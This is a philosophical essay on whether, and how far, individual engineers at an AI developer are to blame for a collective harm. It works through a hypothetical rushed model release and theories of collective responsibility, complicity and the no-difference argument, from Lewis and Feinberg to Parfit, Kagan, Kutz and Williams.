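# Individual responsibility of engineers for collective harms from AI development

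## How can one member be to blame for what a group did?

A collective harm is one that many people produce together, through action or inaction, and often no single contribution would have been enough to cause it. Stock examples include riots, river pollution and defective cars. Philosophers disagree about what such a harm implies for each person involved. Some blame the group itself and others blame only its members. Anyone who blames members must still decide how to judge a person who took part unwillingly or tried to stop the harm. The question is now a practical one for engineers who develop artificial intelligence (AI), since hundreds of people may work on one model and very few of them decide what the company does with it.

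### Five workers at one developer

Imagine that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has two rivals close behind. To stay ahead, its executives release a new model before the safety team has finished testing it. Some months later, criminals use the model to break into hospital computer systems, and patients die. Nobody at the company wanted this, and most of the staff had no say in the release.

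Five of the people who worked there are:

- A, who leads pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data) and wants the company to win the race;
- B, who writes training code, thinks the project too risky and stays;
- C, who maintains the computing cluster on which the models train and never asks what they can do;
- D, who does safety work, meaning work intended to make models less likely to cause harm, and who argued against the release;
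- E, who resigned before the release and spoke publicly about the danger.

A is an active participant, who contributes directly to the harmful project and shares its aim. That aim is to build and release the strongest model first, and A can share it without wishing harm on anyone. B is a reluctant participant, who contributes while disapproving, under pressure or for lack of a better option. C is a passive participant, who supports the project indirectly, or lets it go ahead, without promoting or opposing it. D and E are resisters, who act against the project from inside the group or by leaving it.

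This fourfold division appears to have no single author. It combines distinctions that philosophers drew separately for different purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* contrasts the instigators of a looting mob with "reluctant participants" who stay at the edge of the riot. Gregory Mellema, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), separates people who command or counsel a wrong from people who consent to it, praise it or fail to stop it. The same entry describes how Jan Narveson sorts groups by whether members are free to join and free to leave, which is relevant to reluctance. It also discusses whether members who go out of their way to prevent the harm escape blame.

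The four labels describe what a person contributed and the attitude behind it, but not how much blame the person deserves. People also move between labels. E may have written training code for three years before resigning, and resigning does not undo that contribution.

### What "responsible" can mean

Saying that B is responsible for the deaths at the hospitals could mean that B helped to cause them, that B deserves blame, that B owes the victims something, or that B had a duty to prevent the deaths. One of these claims can easily be true without the others, and much of the confusion in arguments about AI workers comes from switching between them.

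Someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it. A bus driver whose brakes fail causes a crash but may have done nothing wrong, and the person who skipped the brake inspection is a better candidate for blame. The example comes from the legal scholar Erin Miller, whose *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (2021) also distinguishes compensation from blame. Insurers pay for collisions for which none of their employees could be to blame, and a babysitter has to clean up the child's mess. So a court might make the developer pay the hospitals, and the payment might shrink everyone's bonus, including D's, without anyone having shown that D did wrong.

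Philosophers call a duty to prevent or repair harm forward-looking responsibility, to distinguish it from blame for past conduct. It depends largely on what a person is able to do, and it can fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. Directors who join a company after it has done damage are not to blame for the damage, but in Miller's view they ought to vote to repair it. Similarly, even if E is blameless, E knows how the company made its decisions and may therefore have a duty to help investigators. A person who neglects a duty to prevent harm, however, may deserve blame for the neglect.

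### Control, knowledge and excuses

Most accounts of blame have two conditions. The person must have had control, meaning that she could have acted otherwise and that what she did, or failed to do, had some bearing on the outcome. She must also have either known what she was doing or been in a position where she should have known. In Miller's slightly different version, someone is to blame for a bad outcome only if she contributed to it with "inadequate moral care", meaning that she gave too little weight to other people's interests when deciding how to act.

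Philosophers disagree about whether people can be blamed for failing to know what they should have known. H. D. Lewis argued in *Collective Responsibility* (1948) that people are morally guilty only for conduct that they themselves believed to be wrong. Read strictly, this would clear C, who never thought about the matter, and would also clear A if A sincerely believes that winning the race is good for the world. Miller's account implies otherwise. A healthy young bus passenger who doesn't notice an old man struggling to stand beside her may show a lack of care by not noticing, because people who care about others tend to look. On this view, C's ignorance can't excuse C until we know why C was ignorant. A defender of Lewis can reasonably reply that deciding not to ask is itself an act, and that C may have known at the time that it was wrong. But if C never felt that it was wrong, the two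 accounts still conflict, and Miller's is more plausible for work on a dangerous product, because Lewis's would make the least curious employees the safest from blame.

A person who meets both conditions can still have a defence, either a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason that makes the act permissible. An excuse leaves the act wrong but lowers or removes the blame for it. Miller's bus passenger is justified if she stays in her seat because she is severely ill or holding a heavy child, since she may put her own need first. She has an excuse if she stays because she is blind and did not know that the man was there.

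B might offer either a justification or an excuse. If B says, "If I leave, someone careless will write this code," B is trying to justify the work. This succeeds only if the claim is true and is the kind of reason that can make the work permissible. If B instead points to a residence permit that depends on the job and a family that depends on the permit, this is more naturally an excuse. B concedes that writing the code was wrong and asks others to think less badly of B for doing it. The distinction affects what B ought to do next, because a person with a justification may carry on, whereas someone with only an excuse still has a reason to stop as soon as stopping becomes bearable.

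### Can the company itself be to blame?

The questions so far have been about individuals. But many people would say that the company that developed the AI is to blame, and would mean more than that certain employees are. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether this idea makes sense.

Writing in January 1948, with the guilt of the German people in mind, Lewis called the idea of collective responsibility "barbarous". He took it as the most certain principle in ethics that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. He argued that if people literally shared responsibility, they would all deserve the same praise and blame, and there would be no moral difference between one life and another. He also argued that people make this mistake because they confuse moral guilt with practical arrangements, as when a teacher who cannot find the culprits punishes the whole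 class, a prime minister takes the blame for a subordinate, or a defeated country pays reparations that fall on children. Lewis allowed that such arrangements may be useful, but he denied that being punished with the class makes an innocent pupil a worse person.

Lewis then described a burglary involving five people. A hardened thief carries it out with a somewhat unwilling novice whom he has pressed into helping. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies information, someone else covers the escape, and a dealer sells the goods. Lewis wrote, "It is not one crime that we have but many." Each person answers for his own part rather than for a share of a single crime, and the man with the grudge might turn out to be the worst of them, even though he never entered the house.

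Lewis's argument about equal blame counts against the theologians he had in view, who taught that all are involved in the sins of all, but not against anyone who thinks a group's members share its guilt unequally. His diagnosis is stronger because it relies on the difference between paying for a harm and being to blame for it. His practical advice about Germany also applies to the developer. He wanted people to stop asking about the nation's record and ask what they could reasonably have expected of an average citizen, given that citizen's ignorance, small influence and difficulty in seeing what was coming. C would do better under that test than if judged by what the company did.

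Twenty years later Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, took a cooler look at the practices that Lewis disliked. He distinguished four arrangements under which people hold a group liable, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

| Arrangement | Example | At the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group answers although only some members were at fault | A clan pays for one member's crime; a ship's crew loses shore leave | Damages reduce every employee's bonus |
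| Every member has the same fault, whether or not it led to harm | Many people drive home drunk and one of them hits someone | Staff at three companies skip the same tests, and criminals happen to use one company's model |
| Every member's fault contributed to the harm | A mob | Each person on a team signs off results without reading them |
| The fault belongs to the group and does not divide among its members | An organisation that is at fault as an organisation | The company's way of making decisions is defective |

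Only the arrangement in the last row needs a group that can be at fault in its own right. The drunk-driving case needs only the ordinary idea of personal fault. Feinberg comments that the driver who hits someone is guilty of more than the other drunk drivers, because he has injured someone, but is not necessarily more guilty than they are. Similarly, engineers at a rival that took the same risks and was lucky could not treat the hospital attack as a reason to think themselves less guilty.

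For the last row, a philosopher has to explain how an organisation can act and choose. Peter French, an early defender of the idea that it can, distinguished an aggregate, which is just a collection of people like a crowd on a pavement, from a conglomerate, whose identity does not depend on who belongs to it. A company is a conglomerate because it has procedures for making decisions, standards of conduct that it enforces on members, and defined roles with certain powers. It remains the same company, with the same debts, even if its whole staff changes over ten years.

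Christian List and Philip Pettit set stricter conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a group as an agent if it has something that functions as beliefs, something that functions as aims, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Such a group deserves blame only if the matter is grave, the group knew what it was doing, and it had control over its action. A voting puzzle shows why they think an organisation's judgement can differ from the sum of its members' judgements. Suppose three directors must decide on a release, and company policy permits it only if the danger tests were sound and the safeguards are adequate.

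| Director | Were the tests sound? | Are the safeguards adequate? | So release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition separately and applies its policy to the results, the company releases the model even though two of the three directors believe it should not. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organised group of the right kind bears a responsibility that does not reduce to that of individuals. He adds that recognising this may help to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which individuals bear less responsibility than the harm seems to call for.

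Critics accept the puzzle but reject the conclusion. Szigeti argues in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* that looking at the individuals leaves nothing out. Either some of them culpably did wrong, or the harm did not come from culpable wrongdoing and was a misfortune. In the case of the three directors, one would ask who chose that way of voting, whether anyone saw what it could produce, and why neither dissenter demanded a final vote on the release itself. The puzzle shows that a company can do what most of its directors reject, but a further argument is needed to show that no director is to blame for it.

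There are positions in between. Downie, in *Collective Responsibility*, accepted that we cannot always break a group's responsibility down into that of its members, but denied that what remains is moral responsibility. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, thinks that groups can be responsible in some ways and not in others. Some corporations, which Knudsen calls "group psychopaths", can deliberate and decide but cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons. On his view, people can sensibly disapprove of such a company's judgement, but resentment at its lack of regard for them is out of place, because it is incapable of regard. If the imaginary developer is like that, there is less point in blaming it than its critics may suppose, and the people inside it who can respond to moral reasons matter more.

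### From the company to its staff

If List and Pettit are right and the developer is to blame, it does not follow that A, B, C, D or E is to blame, just as a company can be a century old without employing anyone who is. French, who believed firmly that corporations can be guilty, agreed that a group's blame does not by itself imply that its members are to blame. It does not imply that they are blameless either. French expected many of them to be at fault for something, and the way to find out is to look at what each one did.

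Some philosophers have wanted a more direct route, in which a group's blame passes down to every member, perhaps in a weaker form. Miller tests this idea with the case of a car manufacturer. Three engineers review a cheaper ignition switch. One insists that it is unsafe, another has doubts but thinks it is safe, and the senior engineer is sure it is safe. They vote, and the senior engineer writes the single report that company policy allows. An executive relies on the report, and the board defers to the executive and approves the switch by nine votes to one. The company later triples production, and six drivers die.

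In a second version of the story, the engineer who objected keeps going back to her superiors, pleads with her colleagues, writes to board members without knowing that the company screens their mail, and publishes her concerns online. The company demotes her. Miller calls her "Heroic" and asks what she could be to blame for. If membership alone were enough for blame, she would share it with the people who ignored her. Miller thinks it doesn't help to say that her share is a special, light kind of blame that doesn't justify resentment or punishment, because blame light enough to be fair to Heroic wouldn't push anyone else to change the company.

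D is Heroic's counterpart at the developer, at least in arguing against the release, and the case against blaming D merely for being a member seems sound. It also covers people who did not resist. Miller would excuse employees who knew nothing of a decision or the procedure behind it, and employees who could not influence either. A mailroom clerk usually meets both conditions, while a cleaner who overhears the board still meets the second.

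Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, warns of the opposite danger. If blaming a company implied nothing about anyone in it, no one would have to do anything differently as a result. Ludwig concludes that any true claim about a group's moral responsibility must reduce to claims about its members, with no further responsibility belonging to the group itself. Someone who believes in group agents need not go that far, and can hold that both the company and certain people in it are to blame. But as both Miller and Ludwig point out, a company has no conscience apart from those of its staff, so anyone who wants the developer to change has to reach particular people.

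Hannah Arendt also argued that spreading guilt widely shelters the people who actually committed the crimes. She recalled that after the war many Germans declared that they were all guilty, which sounded noble, but "where all are guilty, nobody is." Her essay *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to Feinberg's paper, agrees with him that people can be liable for things they have not done but cannot be guilty of them, because guilt is personal and attaches to an act. Everyone else still bears responsibility as a member of a political community, which may oblige them to make amends for what others did in its name without making them guilty of it.

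Her distinction only partly fits the developer. It lets B and C say "this is ours to put right" without confessing guilt, and it is a reason to avoid a company-wide apology that hides the role of the executives who chose the release date. But most people are born into their nation, whereas an engineer chose to take the job, draws the salary and could resign. Taking the job and staying in it are acts, and the engineer can be guilty of them if they were wrong.

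### Too many hands

In any large organisation, it is hard to find out what each person did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper on public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it may be impossible to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. She observed that teams write programs in pieces, often on top of components that other people wrote earlier, so when the finished system harms someone, there may be no single author to hold to account. Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues later used the phrase more narrowly, for cases where a collective is morally responsible for something but none of its members is.

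These are different problems. An outsider may be unable to identify the guilty person because the records are poor or the organisation is opaque, in which case better records would help. In van de Poel's version, there is no guilty person to identify.

Miller's ignition switch example shows how a company can create the appearance of such a gap without anyone intending it. Policies require people to defer, so we can infer little from the board's vote about what the directors would have decided on their own. The work is divided so that the engineers judge the switch but not the decision to build the cars, which the directors make without seeing the data on the switch. Employees share doubts with one another, but nobody gathers these doubts and takes them to the board.

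Care that is enough in private life can be too little at scale. A driver who buys one spare part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously. But if a manufacturer installs a million of them, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent, so people could die even if everyone involved took ordinary care. Those who build a model that millions of people use face the same difficulty.

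She replies that people who are unusually dangerous to others, or unusually able to protect them, must take more than ordinary care to show the same concern as everyone else. Someone with a deadly infection must take precautions that would be absurd for a healthy person, and a dermatologist who spots a lethal mark on a stranger's skin may have to speak up where someone without that training need not. Working inside a powerful organisation increases the harm a person can do and prevent. A member may therefore have to investigate more, ask more questions and press moral objections harder than if she were acting alone.

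Members with enough knowledge and authority to shape the organisation's rules have a heavier duty, which Miller compares to that of parents or the owners of dangerous dogs. They must make sure that the organisation is set up to detect when it is about to hurt someone. These duties make it easier to identify who is to blame for the switch. The senior engineer dismissed his colleagues' doubts when lives were at stake. Others never took their doubts beyond the official channel. Above all, someone designed a safety process with three reviewers, one report and no room for dissent or appeal, and others knowingly kept it.

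On this account, the people most to blame at the AI developer are the executives who cut testing short and whoever made it possible for them to do so. A is probably next, because the head of pretraining knows what the model can do and people listen when A objects. C has little power, and a cluster engineer who could neither have learned about the release nor influenced it would not be to blame. But C was ignorant because C never asked, and Miller's standard requires people in such places to ask. She ties this demand to a person's position but does not say how much it requires of someone at C's level, which is a weakness for anyone who wants a rule that C could have applied at the time.

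The account also implies that nobody is to blame for some harms. If every member had met these higher duties and patients had still died, Szigeti would call the deaths a misfortune, while List might still hold the company responsible. Their disagreement is about the company, and it gives no reason to blame a member who did everything she should have done.

Miller's reply is less convincing for the race between companies than for a single company. The competing developers are closer to French's aggregate than to his conglomerate, because they have no common board and nobody whose job is to maintain the rules. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a chance collection of people can be to blame for failing to organise. In her example, three pedestrians find a man bleeding in a collapsed building and cannot agree on what to do. Miller agrees that bystanders who could form a human chain to reach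 a drowning swimmer have a duty to try to coordinate. But those bystanders can talk to one another and are not competing. An engineer in a race between companies can push for an agreement among them but has very little power to bring one about, and any colleague who does not want to listen can reply that a rival would have released a similar model within weeks anyway.

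## Is an engineer to blame if the harm would have happened anyway?

That reply is one version of the no-difference argument, which people also use about voting, flying and buying meat. Suppose that B, the reluctant engineer, uses it after the attack on the hospitals:

1. The attack would have happened even if B had not worked on the model.
2. People are responsible only for the difference that their own conduct makes.
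3. So B is not responsible for the attack.

The first step is a factual claim, and B could easily be wrong about it. The second is a moral claim, closely related to what Ludwig calls the Absolution Principle, under which a member of a group has no responsibility at all for harm the group would have caused without that member's contribution.

B might have either of two facts in mind. The harm may be overdetermined, meaning that more people contributed than were needed to cause it, so removing one contribution would change nothing. For example, forty people may write training code when thirty-nine would have finished on time. Or B may be replaceable, meaning that the team needed all forty people but the company would have hired someone else to do B's job.

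Replaceability looks like a weaker defence than overdetermination. A hired killer might say that his client would otherwise have hired someone else, but he alone still killed the victim. Ludwig agrees, in a footnote, that someone who causes a harm alone is fully responsible for it even if another person would otherwise have stepped in. Overdetermination is harder to answer because the same harm would have occurred even if B had done nothing and no one had taken B's place.

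### More than enough hands

Ludwig considers a gang of ten who beat a man to death, when the blows of any nine would have killed him. Under the Absolution Principle, none of the ten is responsible. If they had hit him less hard, so that it took all ten to kill him, all ten would be responsible. The principle would therefore let a gang escape blame by using more violence than it needed, which is absurd.

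Ludwig's most persuasive explanation of why each man is to blame uses a gunman called Two-Gun Pete, who shoots each victim with both pistols at once. Nobody thinks Pete less guilty because one bullet would have been enough. Each gang member likewise intends to help apply more force than is needed to kill the victim, and the only difference is that some of the force comes from other people. Ludwig also points out that an unnecessary contribution can still be part of what actually happened. If ten men suffocate someone by standing on his chest, the weight of all ten kills him, even though four would have been enough.

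B, however, doesn't intend anyone's death. In Ludwig's example of unintended harm, ten men use buckets to fill an aquarium tank and will get a bonus if they finish by noon. They see that a toddler has fallen in, but they keep pouring. Ludwig holds each of them as responsible for the drowning as if he had filled the tank alone. He says the same if the men aren't working together and the aquarium pays anyone a dollar a bucket, which is closer to the position of rival AI developers. But he reaches a different conclusion about twenty bystanders who each take $1,000 from an overturned security van. Each is responsible only for his own theft, because the total loss is just the sum of the twenty thefts. The deaths at the hospitals are more like the drowning, since no engineer caused a separate portion of them.

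The comparison with B is still imperfect, because the men at the tank can see the child, whereas B knew at most that criminals might one day misuse the model. Ludwig also draws a very strong conclusion, that every member of a group bears full blame, however small their contribution. He reaches it while setting aside hierarchy, delegation and the duties of particular jobs, which account for most of the differences between A, B and C. So he gives a good reason to reject the Absolution Principle, but not to think that a cluster engineer and an executive are equally to blame.

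### Harms too small to notice

Some contributions make a difference too slight for anyone to detect. The British moral philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed them in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a hundred armed bandits who enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits return, but they now have moral qualms about stealing a whole lunch, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that he did nobody any significant harm, since no one notices the loss of one bean.

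Glover thought this reasoning was plainly bad. Under his principle of divisibility, if a harm comes in degrees and it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable amount, each act causes a hundredth of that amount. He did not extend this to cases with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where votes short of a majority achieve nothing.

Derek Parfit built on the example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each torturer turned one victim's dial a thousand times, which put that victim in agony. In the New Statesman's retelling of the changed case, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step, too little for any victim to feel. By evening the victims are in as much pain as before. Parfit thought that the torturers act just as wrongly as they did at first. One explanation he considered was that an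 act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

He later withdrew this explanation. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does, because the effects of single acts are enough. Each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is large. To make this total vivid, Parfit suggests imagining that it all falls on a single victim. He also allows that two acts may be equally wrong but not equally blameworthy. Hurting one person badly may take more brutality than hurting a thousand people slightly, so some of the new torturers might have refused under the old system.

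Much harm from AI could resemble the bean theft. If a model makes fraud a little easier, and B's code makes the model a little better, then B may add slightly to the losses of many people. A single disaster that either happens or doesn't, like the hospital attack, is harder to divide this way.

### Why not divide the harm equally?

Two of Parfit's rescue cases show why dividing responsibility for an outcome among the people who caused it fails as a guide to action. Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view. On this view, if forty engineers brought about forty deaths, each would answer for one. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, gives the equivalent for good deeds, where two friends who save a hundred lives get credit for fifty each.

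In the first case, four people can raise a hundred trapped miners to safety. A volunteer could be the fourth, or she could save ten other people elsewhere on her own. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place and the miners will still live. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, she gets credit for 25 lives by joining and ten by leaving, so she joins, and the ten die needlessly. In the second case, nobody can replace her, and she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is still 25, so she leaves to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die.

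In both cases, she should compare what will happen if she joins with what will happen if she doesn't. Her joining saves no additional miners in the first case and a hundred in the second. But each of the other three rescuers in the second case also makes a difference of a hundred, so their differences add up to four hundred even though only a hundred miners can be saved. The differences individuals make therefore need not add up to the total.

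On balance, this helps B. Parfit correctly uses replaceability when he tells the volunteer to consider whether someone else would take her place, but he is advising her on what to do, not judging how much credit or blame she deserves afterwards. In the 1988 draft, he imagines two men shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would kill him. Neither man made things worse for him, so in one sense neither acted wrongly. Yet if each intended to kill him and didn't know about the other, Parfit sees no injustice in punishing both as murderers. He denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

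Parfit's judgment of the two men depends partly on what they believed. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other more likely to do so and was wrong to agree. If they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, Parfit asks about their motives. He also thinks one ought to refuse when refusing has no drawback and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will refuse too. That advice is less useful to B, who might lose a residence permit by refusing. When a lone refusal has a real drawback, Parfit concedes, it can make the outcome slightly worse, and people need some way to act together.

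### A small chance of a large effect

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, disputes the first step of the no-difference argument. He writes as a consequentialist, judging acts only by their results, so he can't reply that taking part is wrong in itself. He argues instead that people who think they make no difference usually don't know this, and that they have a small chance of making a large difference.

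He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but whenever sales reach a multiple of 25 the butcher orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has one chance in 25 of affecting 25 birds, so the expected effect is one bird, exactly as if the butcher ordered each chicken individually. To put invented values on it, let a chicken's suffering count as −10 and the pleasure of eating it as +1. The expected value of buying is then:

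(24/25 × 1) + (1/25 × (1 − 250)) = −9

In general, if *n* people act and together cause a harm of size *H* and a benefit of size *G*, each act has an expected value of (*G* − *H*)/*n*. So if the group does more harm than good, the average member also does more harm than good in expectation.

Kagan then corrects the simplification that only the 25th customer matters. If exactly 25 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away, but if 67 people buy, nobody could have, because the butcher orders two crates either way. A shopper who has no idea of the total still has a one in 25 chance of making a difference. But if she learns from a reliable source that 66 other people will buy chickens that day, she knows that her purchase does no harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't object to it.

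Kagan thinks the torturers can't defend themselves by saying that their individual effects are imperceptible either. Suppose a machine has a thousand switches. The victim says he feels no pain when they are all off and that he is in agony when they are all on. If no single switch changed how he felt, his answer could never change. So some switch must make a difference, even if he would struggle to identify it by comparing one setting with the next. Kagan concludes that in every such case some act triggers an effect, so any one person's act might make a difference.

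The same calculation works for the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company releases models only on the first of each month, and that B's code makes a model ready two days sooner. Usually this won't change the release date, but there is about a one in fifteen chance that it will let the model meet a release date it would otherwise have missed, and so come out thirty days earlier. On average, then, B should expect to advance the release by one-fifteenth of thirty days, or two days.

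Mark Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that calculations like this rely on ignorance that people in the real world seldom have. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. This is the kind of threshold Kagan requires, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. One purchase would need a one in 5,000 chance of being decisive to have an expected effect of one shirt. Anyone who knows the sales record can see that the chance is far smaller, because sales never come near the threshold.

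Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain many such buffers. Shops throw meat away, wholesalers sell old stock for dog food, and ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, almost regardless of small changes in price. The buffers needn't be large to have this effect, but they must be reliable. The most important factor is how far the current situation is from the nearest threshold, which Kagan's average leaves out.

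Engineers often know something about that distance. If the chips for the next training run won't arrive until March and the code will be ready in January, B's two days won't make the run start any sooner. But if the code is the only thing holding up a release, those two days may matter more than average. Whether Budolfson's objection clears an engineer therefore depends on facts about the schedule that B may know better than any critic, which gives B a reason to be honest about them. Budolfson considers it a defect in consequentialism that it can't condemn some acts that seem wrong, so he doesn't conclude that people may do as they like when they make no difference.

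### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky thinks the whole debate has wrongly assumed that anything such an act does towards the outcome is superfluous (*What Is the Point of Helping?*). Some causal contributions still don't help, because they are surplus rather than progress towards the outcome.

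In Parfit's water cart example, many wounded men are dying of thirst in a desert, and many people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart. The drivers will share the water among all the men, so one pint gives each man only an extra drop, too little to notice. Pouring a pint into a half-empty cart still seems to help, but pouring one into a cart that is already overflowing does not. In Nefsky's 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, whether an act can help depends roughly on whether, at the time of acting, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people contribute.

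Applied to harm, this test distinguishes cases that the no-difference argument treats alike. If B joins a project that could still stall for lack of engineers, B's work helps the project, even if it later turns out that the team had one person too many. If the project already has far more engineers than it can use, B's work may be surplus in Nefsky's sense. The case is less clear if a replacement is waiting, because the project is in no danger of running short, yet B is doing the work that moves it forward. More applicants would make B's contribution look more superfluous, even though B's work would be the same.

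Nye and colleagues object that reasons to help people should be proportional to the expected benefit to them. If helping has no expected effect on anyone, it is hard to see how much weight it should get against other uses of the same time or money. The objection is serious for someone choosing which of several carts should get a pint of water. It has less force for questions of blame, since we already blame people for helping with a crime without first calculating how much their help achieved.

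### Taking part

If helping with a crime can be blameworthy whatever the help achieves, perhaps taking part is what matters. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Ben Eggleston argued that Parfit's 1984 explanation committed Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting equal shares. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, embraces the view that participation itself has moral weight, which Parfit did not want to accept.

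In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz holds that people who intentionally participate in a wrong or harm are accountable for what the other participants do and for what the group does together, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. His main example is the bombing of Dresden. Nearly 800 British bombers attacked the city on the night of 13 February 1945, and American aircraft followed the next day. The raids and the firestorm killed about 25,000 people. The result would have been almost the same without any one airman, or even his whole crew. Kutz thinks that every airman was nonetheless accountable for the destruction, because each had set out to do his part in it.

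This view has the advantage of matching how people who take part in collective harms often see themselves. An airman who said "the city would have burned without me" would be right, but he would also seem to have missed what was troubling about what he did that night. Kutz also uses "accountability" to mean more than blame, including owing the victims acknowledgement or repair. This makes his claim about an airman who had little choice easier to accept.

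His account covers people who don't share the group's aim. He requires an intention to do one's own part in a joint activity, and someone can have this intention without wanting the activity to succeed. A navigator who thinks the raid is pointless but plots the course because that is his job still intends to guide the aircraft to Dresden. Likewise, B writes training code as part of making the model. B's doubts may affect how much blame B deserves, but B is still a participant.

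The problem is that Kutz's account also makes nearly everyone else accountable. C keeps the cluster running so that the models can train. D's safety tests are part of preparing the model for release, even though D argued against releasing it early, and E did three years of ordinary work before resigning. A defender of Kutz can reply that accountability has degrees, and that D's efforts to stop the release count in D's favour, but this reply uses something other than participation to decide how accountable each person is.

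The Dresden case also differs from the developer's in what the participants were doing together. The crews' joint project was to set fire to a city, whereas the developer's staff were building and releasing a model, and somebody else attacked the hospitals. Kutz's principle makes B accountable for a reckless release if B took part in one, but holding B accountable for the deaths requires a further argument, such as Ludwig's about the tank.

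In a later paper on accounts of this kind, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky argues that participation can't be the whole explanation. She thinks that unless a person's choice can influence the outcome, it is unclear why the outcome gives that person any reason to choose one way or the other. Other moral considerations can then build on that influence. She may well be right about reasons for future action, but it doesn't follow that someone who has already taken part can cite a lack of influence as a defence, and Dresden is a good reason to doubt that they can.

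Budolfson raises a different worry about complicity, that a single purchase can't benefit a chicken farm if it doesn't change the farm's revenue. Even if this is true of shoppers, it has little bearing on employees. B's code goes directly to the company, which uses it and pays for it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case about replaceability comes from Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, is putting the family under strain. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job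 will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

Williams says that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would think George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and work on the weapons would go more slowly. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. He argues that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, which differs from our responsibility for what other people do if we fail to prevent it. Requiring George to abandon his deepest convictions because of someone else's plans treats him as a channel through which good and bad results flow, and attacks his integrity.

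One reply is that George is being self-indulgent, because his refusal would do little for anyone the keener chemist's work eventually killed. Williams returned to this charge in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) and answered that it misdescribes the motive. A man who refuses because he cares about what the weapons do is not being self-indulgent. He would be only if he cared mainly about his image as someone who refuses.

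In *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000), Elizabeth Ashford raises a deeper objection, arguing that integrity is worth protecting only if it rests on a reasonably accurate view of one's moral obligations. George's convictions can't settle the matter by themselves, because a person can be sincerely committed to something dreadful. We would still need to know whether it is wrong to help make these weapons when someone else would make them faster.

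In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler took a middle position, allowing people to give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would. On that view, George may refuse or accept the job. This seems the most sensible verdict on his choice, though it helps little in judging him once he is in the laboratory.

The older man's argument also depends on George being worse at the job than his rival would be. George can hardly tell his employer this, and after several years of salary, praise and deadlines he may no longer be slow. The argument holds only if he stays as reluctant as he was when he was hired. B, who has been at the developer for some time, is in a position to know whether B has changed in this way.

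George's case also shows when replaceability can justify taking a job. If the other chemist would do more damage, George can weigh the harm he prevents against the wrong of working on weapons. If the damage would be the same, he can say only that refusing wouldn't have helped. That may answer an objection about the results, but it gives him no positive reason to do the work. Many people who say "someone else would have done it" can claim only that refusing wouldn't have helped, yet they speak as if they had prevented some harm by taking the job.

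### Two days, or a fifth of a day?

Suppose that B's work brings the release forward by 2.0 days, and that if B had left, the company would have hired a replacement who brought it forward by 1.8 days. These numbers are invented, and the days stand in for any extra danger the earlier release causes. There are three ways to count B's contribution.

| What blame tracks | Figure for B | What follows |
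|---|---|---|
| What B's work did | 2.0 days | The replacement is irrelevant |
| What B's presence changed | 0.2 days | B answers for a tenth as much |
| Taking part | None | B answers for the release, however fast B worked |

The figure of 0.2 days is the right one for someone deciding whether to stay if only results matter and a replacement is certain, but often a replacement isn't certain. If the company has only a 60 per cent chance of filling the post in time, B's departure would delay the release by an average of 2.0 − (0.6 × 1.8) = 0.92 days, more than four times as long. B therefore needs to know something about the job market before relying on replaceability.

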